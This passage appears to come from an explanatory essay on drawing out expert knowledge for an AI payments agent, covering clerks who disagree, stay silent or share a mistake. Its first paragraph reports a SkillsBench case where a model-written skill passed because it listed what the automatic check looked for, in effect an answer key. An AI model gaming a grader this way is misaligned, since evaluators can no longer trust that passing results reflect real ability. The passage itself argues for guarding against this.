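The developers also have to keep the test cases out of the training data and instructions. In the SkillsBench study, the clearest success for a model-written skill came from a file that listed the items the automatic check looked for. The file worked as an answer key and would have been little use for any other task.

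### Experts who disagree or stay silent

Showing people real cases can reveal a disagreement, but someone with authority has to settle it. For example, one clerk may think Delta's early payments are fine while another thinks they are a mistake. Gaines and Compton suggest that when two identical cases have different diagnoses, the expert can gather more data or have the system offer both. A doctor can use a report with two possible diagnoses, but a payments agent has to either pay the bill or hold it.

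People may also have good reasons not to answer. When an interviewer shows Clerk A the two furniture invoices, the clerk can easily guess why and may reply that two departments needed chairs. Delivery records might disprove this, but they wouldn't show the real reason. Leaving names off the cases and promising that nobody will get into trouble over past purchases would help, but a clerk who expects the agent to take over their job still has a reason to say little. The head of payments may be just as reluctant to talk about having tolerated 140 split purchases.

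An honest mistake that everyone shares is even harder to catch. If the head of payments has misread the tax rule the same way the clerks have, the office will mark code A as a rule, and the agent will get the error along with an official reason for it. More interviews in the same office would only confirm it. Somebody has to compare the answers with a source outside the office, such as the tax authority's guidance.
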